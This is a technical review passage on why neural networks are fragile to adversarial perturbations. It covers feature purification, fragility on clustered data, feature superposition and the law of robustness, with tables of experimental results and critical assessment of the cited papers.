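The l2 theorem proves only a narrow gap between ordinary and adversarial training. In the main text's case, k = d^0.36, ordinary training fails at radii of 1/k^(0.5+10c) and above, while adversarial training succeeds at radii up to 1/k^(0.5+c), where c is a small positive constant. The two radii differ by a factor of k^(9c). If c were 0.001, k would have to be about 2^111 for that factor to reach 2.

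A rough calculation suggests that the true l2 gap is wider but still modest. An attack along the mixture moves each of the k active neurons by about rk/√d, so it moves the score by about rk²/√d. Without the mixture, an attack can move the score by at most about r√k. The mixture therefore matters only when k exceeds d^(1/3), which is about 22 for 10,000 features. With k = d^0.36, the two radii differ by a factor of about k^(1/9), which reaches 2 with 512 active features out of 34 million.

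The l-infinity gap is larger. Ordinary training fails at a radius of about 1/k², and adversarial training succeeds at about 1/k^1.75, with small constants added to the exponents. For k = 25, the second radius is 2.2 times the first. The thresholding classifier can withstand perturbations of radius of order 1/k, so the theorem doesn't show that adversarial training finds the most robust classifier available.

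### What the proof fixes in advance

Allen-Zhu and Li simplify training in several ways:

- The network has d^(1+c₀) pairs of units, where c₀ is a very small constant such as 0.0001. The slight excess over d ensures that at least one neuron specialises in each feature.
- All neurons share one threshold, which rises on a fixed schedule and then stops at 1/k^0.5001.
- The output weights stay at 1, and random noise added before each activation smooths the ReLU.
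- Adversarial training starts from the network that ordinary training produced.

The width condition gives little support to the idea that larger networks are more robust. Allen-Zhu and Li state that their proof extends to wider networks because more neurons don't hurt, but they don't prove that the extra neurons improve robustness.

The threshold schedule matters more, because the network's robustness depends on a threshold that it is given rather than learns. Allen-Zhu and Li reply that gradient descent would raise the threshold on its own if the inputs contained enough spike noise, but they omit the proof. They also point out that the schedule strengthens their negative result, because ordinary training produces fragile features even with well-chosen thresholds.

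In practice, adversarial training usually starts from random weights. Allen-Zhu and Li expect that it then avoids the mixture from the beginning, but they don't prove this. They compared the two starting points on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-34, a 34-layer image network. After ordinary training, the network had 93.9% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy under every attack in the table.

| Attack | Robust accuracy (clean accuracy), random start | Robust accuracy (clean accuracy), ordinary training first |
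|---|---|---|
| l-infinity, 4/255 | 61.4% (82.3%) | 61.9% (83.9%) |
| l-infinity, 8/255 | 45.7% (71.6%) | 46.0% (73.7%) |
| l2, 0.5 | 59.8% (78.3%) | 60.0% (79.2%) |
| l2, 1 | 42.3% (64.3%) | 42.2% (65.5%) |

The starting point made almost no difference to robust accuracy. Similar accuracies don't prove that the two networks learned similar features, however.

### Do real networks contain dense mixtures?

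If purification happens in real networks, a neuron's weights should point in nearly the same direction before and after adversarial training. Allen-Zhu and Li measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel weights and 0 for perpendicular ones. They give 0.8 as an example of a high value and 0.2 as a low one. In AlexNet and ResNet-34, they report that most neurons' weights after ordinary training were highly similar to their weights after adversarial training. Similarity to the random starting weights was low, as was similarity between different neurons.

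For ResNet-34, they tested one layer at a time. They first trained the whole network adversarially, then froze the layers below the chosen one and replaced the remaining weights with random values. Ordinary training of the remaining layers gave 0% robust accuracy, even though the frozen layers came from a robust network. Adversarial training of the same layers restored robustness.

The small change in weights is weaker evidence than it seems. Allen-Zhu and Li stopped the last stage as soon as accuracy had recovered, because individual neurons might otherwise drift much further. Stopping early makes the weights before and after that stage more likely to be similar. A small change that restores robustness could also have removed something other than a dense mixture.

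If ordinary networks contain dense mixtures, attacks on them should combine many features, while attacks on purified networks should combine few. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this by using the Lasso to rebuild perturbations from the features of adversarially trained networks. In AlexNet and two ResNets, perturbations that fooled ordinary networks took more features to rebuild than those that fooled robust ones, as the theory predicts. Real perturbations may still have other structure that the sparse model leaves out.

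### Fragile solutions on clustered data

Ordinary training also produces fragile networks on data with a different structure. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) studied robustness on the training points. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to new inputs drawn from clusters. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) identified which features the network learns during training. All three papers consider two-layer ReLU networks and l2 perturbations.

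| Data | Radius that some network withstands | Radius that defeats the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| m training points of length √d, nearly perpendicular (Vardi and colleagues) | order √d | order √(d/m) |
| k clusters with centres of length √d, nearly perpendicular (Frei and colleagues) | √d/8 | order √(d/k) |
| k clusters with centres of length √d, exactly perpendicular (Li, Pan and colleagues) | order √d | order √(d/k) |

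The bounds in the right-hand column require each label to cover a constant share of the points or clusters.

Vardi and colleagues' proof relies on an earlier result about gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. With the usual losses, once gradient flow classifies every training point correctly, the direction of the weights converges to a stationary point of an optimization problem. The problem is to find the smallest weights that give every training point a score of at least 1 on the correct side. For a linear classifier, solving it gives the most robust boundary in the l2 norm. Vardi and colleagues show that for a two-layer network, every stationary point can be fragile.

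Their simplest example has d training points, each at distance √d from the origin along its own axis, half of them labelled +1 and half −1. Consider two networks with one neuron per point and d = 10,000:

- The robust network has neurons with weights of length 0.02 and a bias of −1. Each point activates only its own neuron, and no perturbation shorter than 50 flips the label.
- The fragile network has neurons with weights of length 0.01 and no bias. Each point again gets a score of +1 or −1, but it now sits right at the edge of activating all the other neurons. A perturbation of length 2.83 slightly activates all 5,000 neurons of the opposite class and turns a score of +1 into −1.

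The squared parameters sum to 20,004 for the robust network and 10,001 for the fragile one, so the preference for small weights favors the fragile network. Nearly all of the difference comes from the biases, which serve the same purpose as the threshold that Allen-Zhu and Li raise by hand.

The theorem applies only to training sets of at most about d/3 points, and far fewer if the points are not almost exactly perpendicular. Vardi and colleagues experimented with up to d^1.5 random points with random labels. After training, at least 92% of the points had nearly the smallest score in the training set, and one short perturbation, added or subtracted according to the label, flipped the network's classification of all of those points.

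Frei and colleagues' result is more relevant to robust error because it covers new inputs, where robustness could differ from robustness on the training points. They prove that the trained network classifies new inputs accurately, but that adding or subtracting a single perturbation changes its classification of nearly all of them. Poor generalisation therefore does not explain the fragility. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example would be robust to perturbations of order √d when the clusters are tight.

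Their conditions are strict at realistic sizes. For d = 10,000 and exactly perpendicular centres, they allow up to 26 clusters if the noise has a total length of about 1. If the noise is about as long as the centres, even two clusters require d above a million.

This clustered data is an extreme case of a sparse signal. The label depends on k features, one for each cluster, and each input contains only one of them. The earlier formula for thresholding therefore predicts an advantage of √k over a linear classifier, which matches the gap in the table. Although the trained network is nonlinear, it is about as fragile as the linear classifier that adds up all the cluster directions.

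Li, Pan and colleagues proved that gradient descent produces this fragility by averaging features. Each neuron's weights converge to a nearly equal mixture of the centres that share a label, instead of pointing to one centre. Their analysis covers a finite number of training steps, which matters because convergence to the stationary points in the other two papers can be extremely slow. The proof requires small starting weights and a fixed output layer.

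Li, Pan and colleagues also found a way to make the network robust without training on adversarial perturbations or making it larger. If the training labels identify the individual cluster instead of just its class, ordinary training learns each centre separately. Grouping the clusters back into two classes then gives a classifier that withstands perturbations of order √d. They report that more detailed labels also improved robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In these cases, a network of the same kind was fragile when trained on class labels alone because those labels did not require it to distinguish the features.

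### Does a wider network avoid the fragile solution?

The theorems of Vardi and colleagues and of Frei and colleagues hold at any width. A wider network can represent the robust solution, but gradient flow still converges to a fragile one. In Vardi and colleagues' experiments, increasing the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons hardly changed the size of the smallest perturbation that flipped the labels. These results concern ordinary training, so they don't rule out a benefit from width in adversarial training.

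Wang and colleagues showed that, over a wide range of widths, adversarial training cannot make a network robust if its weights stay close to their random starting values. Their experiments on MNIST 0s and 1s indicate how far the weights have to move. They scaled the 784-pixel images to length 1, used an l2 perturbation radius of 0.2, and capped how far each neuron's weights could move during adversarial training. Robust accuracy fell to zero when the cap was below roughly 25/√m, where m is the width. With a cap slightly above that, networks could become completely robust to PGD.

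Each neuron's weights therefore have to move less in a wider network, but there are more neurons, and the total distance is about 25 at every width. For 1,000 neurons, the starting weights have a total length of about 885, so this is a change of only about 3%. The outcome of this experiment depends on whether training can move the weights far enough, and it can do so in a network of moderate width as well as in a wide one.

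*Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (Yu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason why width may not help ordinary training. Its theorem covers two-layer networks with all parameters between −1 and 1. The margin of an input is its score multiplied by its true label. Suppose a network of width W₀ can give every training point a margin of at least c₀, but for some perturbed copy of the training set, no network of that width can achieve an average margin above c₁ over the original and perturbed points together. If c₀ is more than twice c₁, a network that minimises the loss on the original points can't be fully robust, however wide it is.

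A short argument shows why the width drops out:

1. A network of width W can combine about W/W₀ copies of the small network. The minimiser must do at least as well, so its average margin on the original points is at least about c₀W/W₀.
2. Any network of width W is also a sum of about W/W₀ small networks. Its average margin over the original and perturbed points together is therefore at most about c₁W/W₀.
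3. The average over the perturbed points alone can then be at most (2c₁ − c₀)W/W₀. This is negative, so the network misclassifies some of them.

Increasing W multiplies all three averages by the same factor, so their signs don't change. The theorem guarantees a robust error of order (c₀ − 2c₁)/(nW₀), minus some correction terms, where n is the input dimension. This guaranteed error is substantial only if c₀ is a sizeable fraction of the largest score that a network of width W₀ can produce.

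Yu and colleagues interpret the result to mean that networks fit simple features first and neglect complex robust ones. But the theorem applies to networks that minimise the training loss, whatever method found them, and does not describe the order in which gradient descent learns features. It is also unclear whether photographs meet the theorem's condition. Prach and Lampert's networks could fit the CIFAR-10 training set robustly, though perhaps with smaller margins than on unperturbed images.

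### When ordinary features are good enough

Ordinary training doesn't always learn the wrong features. Allen-Zhu and Li themselves note that it can reach the best robust accuracy on some data, such as well-behaved mixtures of normal distributions with linear labels.

Mousavi-Hosseini, Javanmard and Erdogdu (2025), in *Robust Feature Learning for Multi-Index Models in High Dimensions*, proved a more general positive result for regression, where the network predicts a number instead of a class. They assumed that the target depends on the input only through its position along a few directions, whose number k stays fixed as the input dimension d grows, and that the part of the input along these directions is statistically independent of the rest. Under these assumptions, some predictor that uses only the k directions has a squared error under l2 attack no higher than that of any other predictor.

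The proof averages an arbitrary predictor over the irrelevant directions. By independence, this loses no information that helps predict the target. Perturbations outside the k relevant directions then don't help the attacker, and the averaged predictor has no more error than the original under perturbations within those directions.

A two-layer network can therefore learn its first layer by ordinary training and use adversarial training only for its second. Neither the number of additional examples needed for robustness nor the width in the theorem depends on d, but both can grow exponentially with k. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues don't prove that the second stage is fast, because finding the worst perturbation at each step can be a hard problem.

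The theorem doesn't contradict feature purification, in which adversarial training has to change the first layer, because its independence condition fails in the sparse model. The label in that model depends on just one direction, the weighted sum of all the features. If the condition held, a predictor that uses only that direction would be the most robust, but here it is as fragile as a linear classifier. The rest of a sparse input reveals which features are active, and the thresholding classifier uses that information to ignore changes to the others. If the inputs were normally distributed with the same variance in every direction, the rest of the input would not reveal which features are active, and under squared error the features from ordinary training would be enough.

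## Do networks with more room for sparse features become more robust?

In the sparse model, the robust network had at least one pair of units for every feature. Real networks may not have that much room, because an image classifier might have to represent far more parts and textures than any of its layers has units. If only a few features are active at a time, a layer can still store more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition.

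The price is interference, which means that each active feature slightly changes the readings of the others. With few features active, the changes are usually small. But an attacker can nudge every feature at once and choose the nudges so that their interference adds up. This gives a second argument from sparse signals for larger networks, since a wider layer has more room per feature and needs less overlap. (The dense mixtures that ordinary training produces are a separate problem, because they arise even with orthogonal features.)

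### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose an input has three features, each 0 or 1, and at most one is active. A two-dimensional layer stores them along three directions of length 1 at 120° to one another, so the inner product of any two is −½. The network adds up the directions of the active features, and it reads feature 1 by taking the inner product of the result with that feature's direction:

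reading of feature 1 = x₁ − ½x₂ − ½x₃

It reports feature 1 as present if the reading exceeds ½. This is correct for all four possible inputs. It would fail if features 1 and 2 were active together, because the reading would then be only ½. The scheme therefore depends on sparsity.

When feature 1 is active, the attacker has to lower the reading from 1 to ½. By the dual-norm formula, the smallest l2 perturbation that does this is ½ divided by √(1 + ¼ + ¼), or 0.41. The smallest l-infinity perturbation is ½ divided by (1 + ½ + ½), or 0.25, which lowers x₁ by 0.25 and raises the two irrelevant features by the same amount.

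If the layer has a third dimension, each feature can have its own dimension, and the reading is x₁. The smallest successful perturbation is then 0.5 in either norm. A fourth dimension would not increase it, and no classifier could do better, because an input with only feature 1 active is at distance 1 from an input with no active features.

Thresholding the reading doesn't remove the attacker's changes, because the layer has already added them together. A network could threshold each feature before the sum, but it would need a unit for each feature, whereas superposition uses fewer units than features.

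### What extra width buys

The same calculation works for n features in m dimensions. An l2 attack of radius r can move the reading of feature i by r times the square root of

(w_i·w₁)² + … + (w_i·w_n)²

where the w's are the feature directions. Averaged over the features, this sum is at least n/m, and it equals n/m for every feature when the directions are spread evenly. (The matrix of inner products has at most m nonzero eigenvalues, which add up to n, so their squares add up to at least n²/m.) With evenly spread directions, the smallest successful l2 perturbation is ½√(m/n) for n ≥ m. Robustness therefore depends on the number of features per dimension, and extra width helps only if the network doesn't fill it with more features.

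In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress and reconstruct sparse inputs. Doubling a network's width doubled the number of features it learned, as long as the available features greatly outnumbered the dimensions.

The table shows what this would mean for a world with 400 features if a network stores up to four per dimension. The last column gives the typical size of the interference when five other features are active, assuming the interference terms have random signs.

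| Width | Features stored | Smallest successful l2 perturbation | Typical interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| 50 | 200 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 400 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 200 | 400 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| 400 | 400 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 800 | 400 | 0.5 | 0 |

Up to width 100, a larger network classifies unperturbed inputs more accurately and has learned more features, but it is no harder to attack. Robustness improves only between widths 100 and 400, once the network has learned all the features.

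*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) finds that when a toy network stores all the features with overlap, both the squared overlap between two features and the error on ordinary inputs fall in proportion to 1/width. Four families of open language models fit the same pattern. But error on ordinary inputs reflects typical interference between features, which can shrink while the worst case stays the same. In the title, "robust" means that the scaling law holds for many distributions of feature frequency, not that the networks resist attacks.

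### Attacks on toy networks

Elhage and colleagues also provided the first evidence linking superposition to adversarial perturbations. Their network computes

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where the columns of W are the feature directions and a negative b suppresses small interference. When the features were dense, the network gave a dimension to each of the most important ones and ignored the rest. As they became sparser, it stored extra features with overlap, at first in opposite pairs (two features at either end of one line) and later in triangles, pentagons and other shapes. Under l2 attacks of 10% of the average input length, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. The formula above predicts this kind of relationship, since the square of the largest shift in a reading is n/m.

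Gorton and Lewis (2025) extended the experiment in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They trained 30 networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions, varying the share of features active in each input from 100% down to 10%. Sparser features led to more superposition. The correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99 under the attack that Elhage and colleagues had derived from the weights.

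With a one-step gradient attack, vulnerability also rose overall but dipped sharply where the networks stored features in opposite pairs. Gorton and Lewis don't explain the dip. It may occur because each pair is at right angles to all the others, so a perturbation that damages one active feature doesn't damage the rest. The dip means that robustness depends on how the features are arranged as well as on the number of features per dimension.

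Neither experiment varied the width. Changing the sparsity changes the test inputs as well as how the network stores them, so it doesn't isolate the effect of having more room for features. Gorton and Lewis argue that the change in inputs should work against their result, because fewer active features leave fewer active ReLU units for an attack to pass through.

### Classifiers with a narrow layer

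*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) varies the network's width. In its toy task, each class has its own group of input coordinates, and the correct label is the class whose coordinates have the largest sum. A linear network compresses the input into a layer of width m, then computes a score for each of k classes.

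This task tolerates some superposition. With three classes in two dimensions, whose directions are 120° apart, the difference between the first two scores is 1.5(x₁ − x₂). The largest feature therefore always gets the highest score, and no attack can change the answer without changing the correct label. This guarantee fails with four classes in two dimensions, for example with directions pointing up, right, down and left. Class 1 then has score x₁ − x₃ and class 2 has x₂ − x₄. Starting from an input with only x₁ = 1, the perturbation (−¼, +¼, +¼, −¼) makes these scores equal. Its length is 0.5, which is less than the 0.71 needed to make x₂ as large as x₁.

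Stevinson and colleagues derived the best l2 attack on the gap between two scores and compared it with the perturbations that PGD found. The cosine similarity was between 0.92 and 0.97, versus about zero for random directions. When they forced one class to stay orthogonal to the others, attacks between the remaining classes did not change its coordinates. This is good evidence that the attacks exploit interference. Stevinson and colleagues also measured robust accuracy at radius 0.2 for different widths and numbers of classes.

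| Width of the layer | One class per dimension | Two per dimension | Three per dimension | Four per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

In this toy setting, more room makes a classifier more robust. The two-dimensional and five-dimensional networks never have the same number of classes, but one comparison comes close. Robust accuracy is 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions and 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions, even though the second task has more classes. In a separate test with as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks changed the prediction without also changing the correct label.

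The result on images is much less encouraging. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer just before the output of a vision transformer, a standard type of image network, and trained the network on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training. They varied the layer's width but kept the number of classes at ten. The attacks had an l-infinity radius of 2/255, a quarter of the usual radius.

| Width of the narrow layer | Average overlap between classes | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
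|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

Making the layer five times wider cut the overlap to a fifth but raised robust accuracy by only 2.3 percentage points. Clean accuracy rose by more than 31 points, so the share of correctly classified images that withstood the attack fell from about 20% to 15%. The remaining overlap of 0.12 is close to 1/9, the overlap between ten directions spread symmetrically, like the three at 120°. This kind of overlap doesn't change which class gets the largest score. The widest version was therefore still fragile even though little harmful interference remained between its classes.

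Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that fragility isn't just a lack of capacity, because accuracy on blurred and noisy images did rise with width, from 50.2% to 77.2%. That is a fair reading, but the figures are also evidence against interference between classes being the main cause of fragility in these networks. Interference did shape the attacks at width 2, where the overlaps between classes predicted how a perturbation would affect the scores of uninvolved classes, with a correlation of 0.89. At width 10, the correlation was 0.16. Without this weakness, the attacks apparently exploited others, perhaps in earlier layers, whose width didn't change. Stevinson and colleagues also say that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability.

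A layer can also use fewer dimensions than it has, so adding dimensions gives features more room only if training spreads the features across them. In a version without the narrow layer, the transformer had 384 dimensions, but between 6 and 29 of them accounted for 95% of the variation. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered that number and made the attacks follow the overlaps more closely.

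### Adversarial training drops features

If superposition makes networks fragile, adversarial training should reduce it. Elhage and colleagues found that it did, but superposition disappeared completely only when they trained against attacks as large as 80% of the input's length. In Gorton and Lewis's toy networks, adversarial training lowered both vulnerability and the number of features per dimension. Features overlapped about twice as much in the networks trained without it.

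Gorton and Lewis measured superposition in real networks indirectly. They trained sparse autoencoders on versions of ResNet-18 with different degrees of adversarial training. These autoencoders rebuild a layer's activity from a few entries in a large learned dictionary. The activity of the more robust versions was easier to rebuild with the same number of entries, as would be expected if they had less superposition. But activity that varies along fewer directions is also easier to rebuild, even if many features share those directions.

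*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) examines how the reduction happens in the same kind of toy network, again with 100 features in 20 dimensions. Thirty features were strong, with values up to 6, and seventy were weak, with values up to 0.2. At each of four sparsity levels, adversarial training dropped exactly the seventy weak features. At the two sparsest levels, ordinary training kept all 100 features, or 5 per dimension, while the robust networks of the same width kept 1.5 per dimension.

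This outcome is unsurprising given the size of the attack. Its radius was a tenth of the average input length, or roughly 0.9 to 1.4, which is enough to erase every active weak feature in a typical input at once, even if each had its own dimension. Extra room could not have protected these features, so it made sense for the network to drop them. The experiment still shows that less superposition after adversarial training is not evidence that the network needed more room, because training for robustness can make a network represent fewer features, which then overlap less.

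### Do larger networks just learn more features?

In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) found that the effect of adversarial training depends on network width. They estimated a layer's effective number of features by measuring how evenly its activity is spread over the entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. The count is 200 if 200 entries share the activity equally, and much lower if a few of them dominate. Their measure of superposition is this count divided by the number of neurons.

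In single-layer networks on MNIST, adversarial training reduced the number of effective features with 8 hidden units and increased it with 512. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it barely changed the total at a quarter of the usual width and raised it sharply at double width. At standard width, early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the number in the deepest layers rose up to fourfold. Harder tasks shifted the effect toward fewer features, with losses of up to 60% on ten-class problems.

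The wide networks became more robust while their measured superposition rose, so at least some of their extra room went to extra features. This contradicts the simple view that a network becomes robust by storing fewer features per dimension. However, the feature count measures how widely activity is spread, and it can rise even if the features interfere less. Bereska and colleagues recommend using the count only for comparisons, and they don't claim to have established causation.

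There is similar evidence from language models. Stevinson and colleagues point out that larger models need larger dictionaries to describe their activity, which suggests that the number of features grows with model size. Text contains a long tail of rare names and facts, so a language model is unlikely to run out of useful features soon. In the 400-feature example, it would still correspond to the upper rows of the table, where widening the network doesn't change the smallest successful perturbation. An image classifier with a narrow task might reach the lower rows sooner.

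Nobody can yet test this directly on an ordinary deep network, because that would require widening the network while holding its features fixed, and those features are unknown. The nearest substitute is to count classes as features, as Stevinson and colleagues did. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) conclude that controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability, but that it is unresolved how common the mechanism is in deep networks. They also describe how Kong and colleagues added room without adding nonzero parameters, by splitting each neuron into several with fewer connections. Accuracy improved, most of all where many features had shared a neuron, but splitting the connections at random worked nearly as well. The effect of that extra room on adversarial robustness is still unknown.

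## Does fitting the training data smoothly require more parameters?

Another argument for larger models, which does not assume sparse signals, uses the Lipschitz constant L, the most a function's output can change per unit change of its input in the l2 norm. If a classifier's score on a training example is +1 or −1, matching the label, no perturbation shorter than 1/L can flip its sign. A function that fits the training data with a small L is therefore robust on that data.

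Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that such a fit is expensive. If a model with p parameters fits n noisy labels on d-dimensional inputs of length about 1, then, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors,

L ≥ √(nd/p)

Fitting n labels takes about n parameters if L can be any size, and about nd if L must be near 1. The table applies the formula with n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, the values for CIFAR-10.

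| Parameters | Parameters per example | Smallest possible L | Largest radius that L can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1 | 55 | 0.018 |
| 1 million | 20 | 12 | 0.08 |
| 20 million | 400 | 2.8 | 0.36 |
| 154 million | 3,072 | 1 | 1 |

The law assumes noisy labels. Let g(x) be the average label at input x, and σ² the average variance of the labels around g(x). Predicting g(x) gives a mean squared error of σ², the noise level. The law applies only to models whose training error is at most σ² − ε, and its full form multiplies the bound by ε/σ. For example, if 5% of ±1 labels are flipped at random, g(x) is ±0.9 and σ² is 0.19. A model can get its training error well below 0.19 only by matching some of the flipped labels, so the law is about the number of parameters needed to memorise noise smoothly.

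### Why smooth functions rarely match random labels

The proof needs inputs on which smooth functions are nearly constant. A distribution satisfies c-isoperimetry if, for every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L and every t ≥ 0,

P( |f(x) − E[f]| ≥ t ) ≤ 2·exp( −dt² / (2cL²) )

The output of f then typically stays within about L√(c/d) of its mean. Normally distributed inputs with variance 1/d per coordinate satisfy this with c = 1. Points spread evenly over a sphere also satisfy it, by the isoperimetric inequality.

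For an exact fit to random labels, half of them +1 and half −1, the argument runs as follows:

1. Fix one function f before drawing the data, and suppose its mean is zero or less. (If the mean is positive, swap the two labels.)
2. To output +1, f has to exceed its mean by at least 1. By isoperimetry, this happens with probability at most 2·exp(−d/(2cL²)).
3. It has to happen at all n/2 inputs labelled +1. These are independent, so the probability that f fits the data is at most about exp(−nd/(4cL²)).
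4. A class of N functions has N chances to fit. By the union bound, probably none of them succeeds unless log N is at least about nd/(4cL²).
5. Rounding each of a model's p parameters to a fine grid leaves a finite number of functions, and log N is then p times a logarithmic factor. Solving for L gives a bound of order √(nd/p).

For approximate fits, Bubeck and Sellke show that a function with training error below the noise level must correlate with the label noise. Isoperimetry makes that correlation unlikely for any single smooth function, and the counting step is the same as for exact fits.

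The constants make a large difference. A network with p 32-bit parameters is one of at most 2^(32p) functions, so step 4 applies to it directly. For normally distributed inputs with CIFAR-10's dimensions and L = 1, the steps above rule out networks with fewer than about 1.7 million parameters. Also using the inputs with the other label doubles this to about 3.5 million, which is 70 times the number of examples but only a fortieth of nd. The law describes how the requirement grows with n and d, so nd itself is not directly comparable to the size of a real network.

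The general theorem gives an even looser bound. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, derives a version with explicit constants. For c = 1, its bound is (ε/512)·√(nd/Q), where Q is at least 3.8 times p. With one parameter per example, this bound reaches 1 only when d is about a million. On a sphere of radius 1, any function that fits both labels already has an L of at least 1, because no two points are more than 2 apart.

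### Which models the law covers

A simple construction shows that the bound has the right order. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are almost certainly at least 1 apart. We can place a bump on each training example that equals the label at its centre and falls to zero at distance ½. The bumps don't overlap, so their sum fits every label with L = 2. Describing this function takes d numbers for each location and one for each label, or n(d + 1) in all. Projecting the inputs onto p/n dimensions first reduces the number of parameters, but it also brings the points closer together, so the bumps must be steeper and L rises to about √(nd/p).

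Like Li, Jin and colleagues' memorising network, this function is useless on new inputs. It outputs zero on almost all of them, yet it is the ideal smooth fit by the law's standard.

The law also needs a limit on the size of the parameters, since a single real number of unlimited precision could encode any smooth function. Bubeck and Sellke show that the law can fail without this limit by constructing a three-layer network with very large parameters and a contrived activation function. Two-layer ReLU networks don't need the limit. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj had conjectured that a two-layer network with m neurons must have L ≥ √(n/m) whatever its weights, and Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proved this up to a logarithmic factor for ReLU and other piecewise-linear activations.

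Shmalo's proof uses the fact that each ReLU neuron bends the network's function along one hyperplane, and bends along different hyperplanes can't cancel. If the function has Lipschitz constant L, no bend can change its slope by more than 2L, so large weights that cancel each other can be rewritten as small ones. The counting argument then works again. The resulting bound depends on the number of distinct bends, so duplicate neurons don't help a network fit the data smoothly. The network needs about one neuron per training example, and Shmalo shows that 2n neurons are enough for n examples when the inputs are well separated in high dimensions.

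Deeper networks might need fewer parameters to fit the data smoothly. For networks with D layers, the proof gives only the weaker bound √(nd/(Dp)). If a network could have nearly as many layers as parameters, this bound would permit a smooth fit with about √(nd) parameters, which matches the lower bound that Li, Jin and colleagues found for robust fitting. Bubeck and Sellke know of no network that gains from depth in this way. The bound barely depends on D if the product of the layers' largest stretching factors stays moderate.

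The law also applies to compressed networks. If only s of the p parameters are nonzero, s replaces p in the bound, except that p still appears inside a logarithm. A small network distilled from a large one has almost the same limit as a small network trained directly.

### The estimate for MNIST

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with the adversarially trained MNIST networks of Mądry and colleagues. MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, so nd is 47 million. But published estimates of the digits' effective dimension, the number of independent ways they vary, are only slightly above 10. Bubeck and Sellke allowed a range of 15 to 150, which gives 0.9 to 9 million parameters. In the experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at around 3 million.

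They call this comparison "highly speculative", while noting that it comes closer than the classical rule of one parameter per example. It is weak evidence, for several reasons:

- The predicted range is tenfold wide, and the jump still falls below it. Even an effective dimension of 10 would give 600,000 parameters.
- An accuracy of 10% is chance level with ten classes, so the smallest networks had apparently learned nothing. The law predicts that L rises gradually as p falls, not that training collapses.
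- MNIST has few wrong labels. In place of label noise, Bubeck and Sellke use the few per cent of test images that reasonably good models get wrong.
- The experiments measured robust test accuracy in the l-infinity norm, whereas the law concerns training error and smoothness in the l2 norm.

Bubeck and Sellke used the same reasoning to suggest that robust ImageNet models may not exist yet because networks are too small. They took ImageNet's effective dimension to be about a hundredth of its 200,000 pixel values and estimated that a robust model would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. The robust networks of the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. Yet one of the studies behind the MNIST figure puts ImageNet's effective dimension at about 40. With 14 million images, that gives 560 million parameters, a size those networks had already reached. Bubeck and Sellke have a reason to use a higher dimension,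 since data confined to a small region behave as if they had more dimensions. But the predicted size changes by a factor of 20 to 200 depending on the effective dimension, which nobody has measured for this purpose.

### Inputs that are less concentrated

Real images may not satisfy isoperimetry. If all images formed a single isoperimetric cloud with moderate c, no smooth function could separate two equally common classes, because its output would be nearly the same everywhere. The theorem therefore also covers mixtures of clouds, such as one cloud per class.

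Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, dropped the isoperimetry assumption. They proved that, for any distribution on a ball of radius 1, fitting below the noise level requires an L of order ε√(n/p). This bound no longer has the factor d, and they conclude that a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough for a smooth fit.

This bound excludes very little, because it exceeds 1 only when p is below ε²n, and Wu and colleagues also proved that a model needs about ε²n parameters to fit below the noise level. von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, explain why a distribution-free argument can't do much better. Any function with values between −1 and 1 has a limited spread whether or not it is smooth, and on a ball of radius 1, smoothness tightens that limit only when L is below 1. The bound is also weaker by a factor of √d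 than the one Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj conjectured, although Wu and colleagues say it confirms the conjecture. The conjecture counts neurons rather than parameters, and each neuron has about d parameters.

Their other result holds for models of any size. As n grows, the training points get closer together, and fitting their noisy labels requires an L of order n^(1/d). They conclude that big data can hurt robustness, and suggest that training on less data may sometimes help. At realistic sizes the effect is negligible. For CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is 1.004, and with an effective dimension of 20 it would be 1.7. Both values must still be divided by a constant of more than 700. The suggestion to use less data also doesn't follow from the theorem, because a smaller training set, though easier to fit smoothly, carries less information about new inputs.

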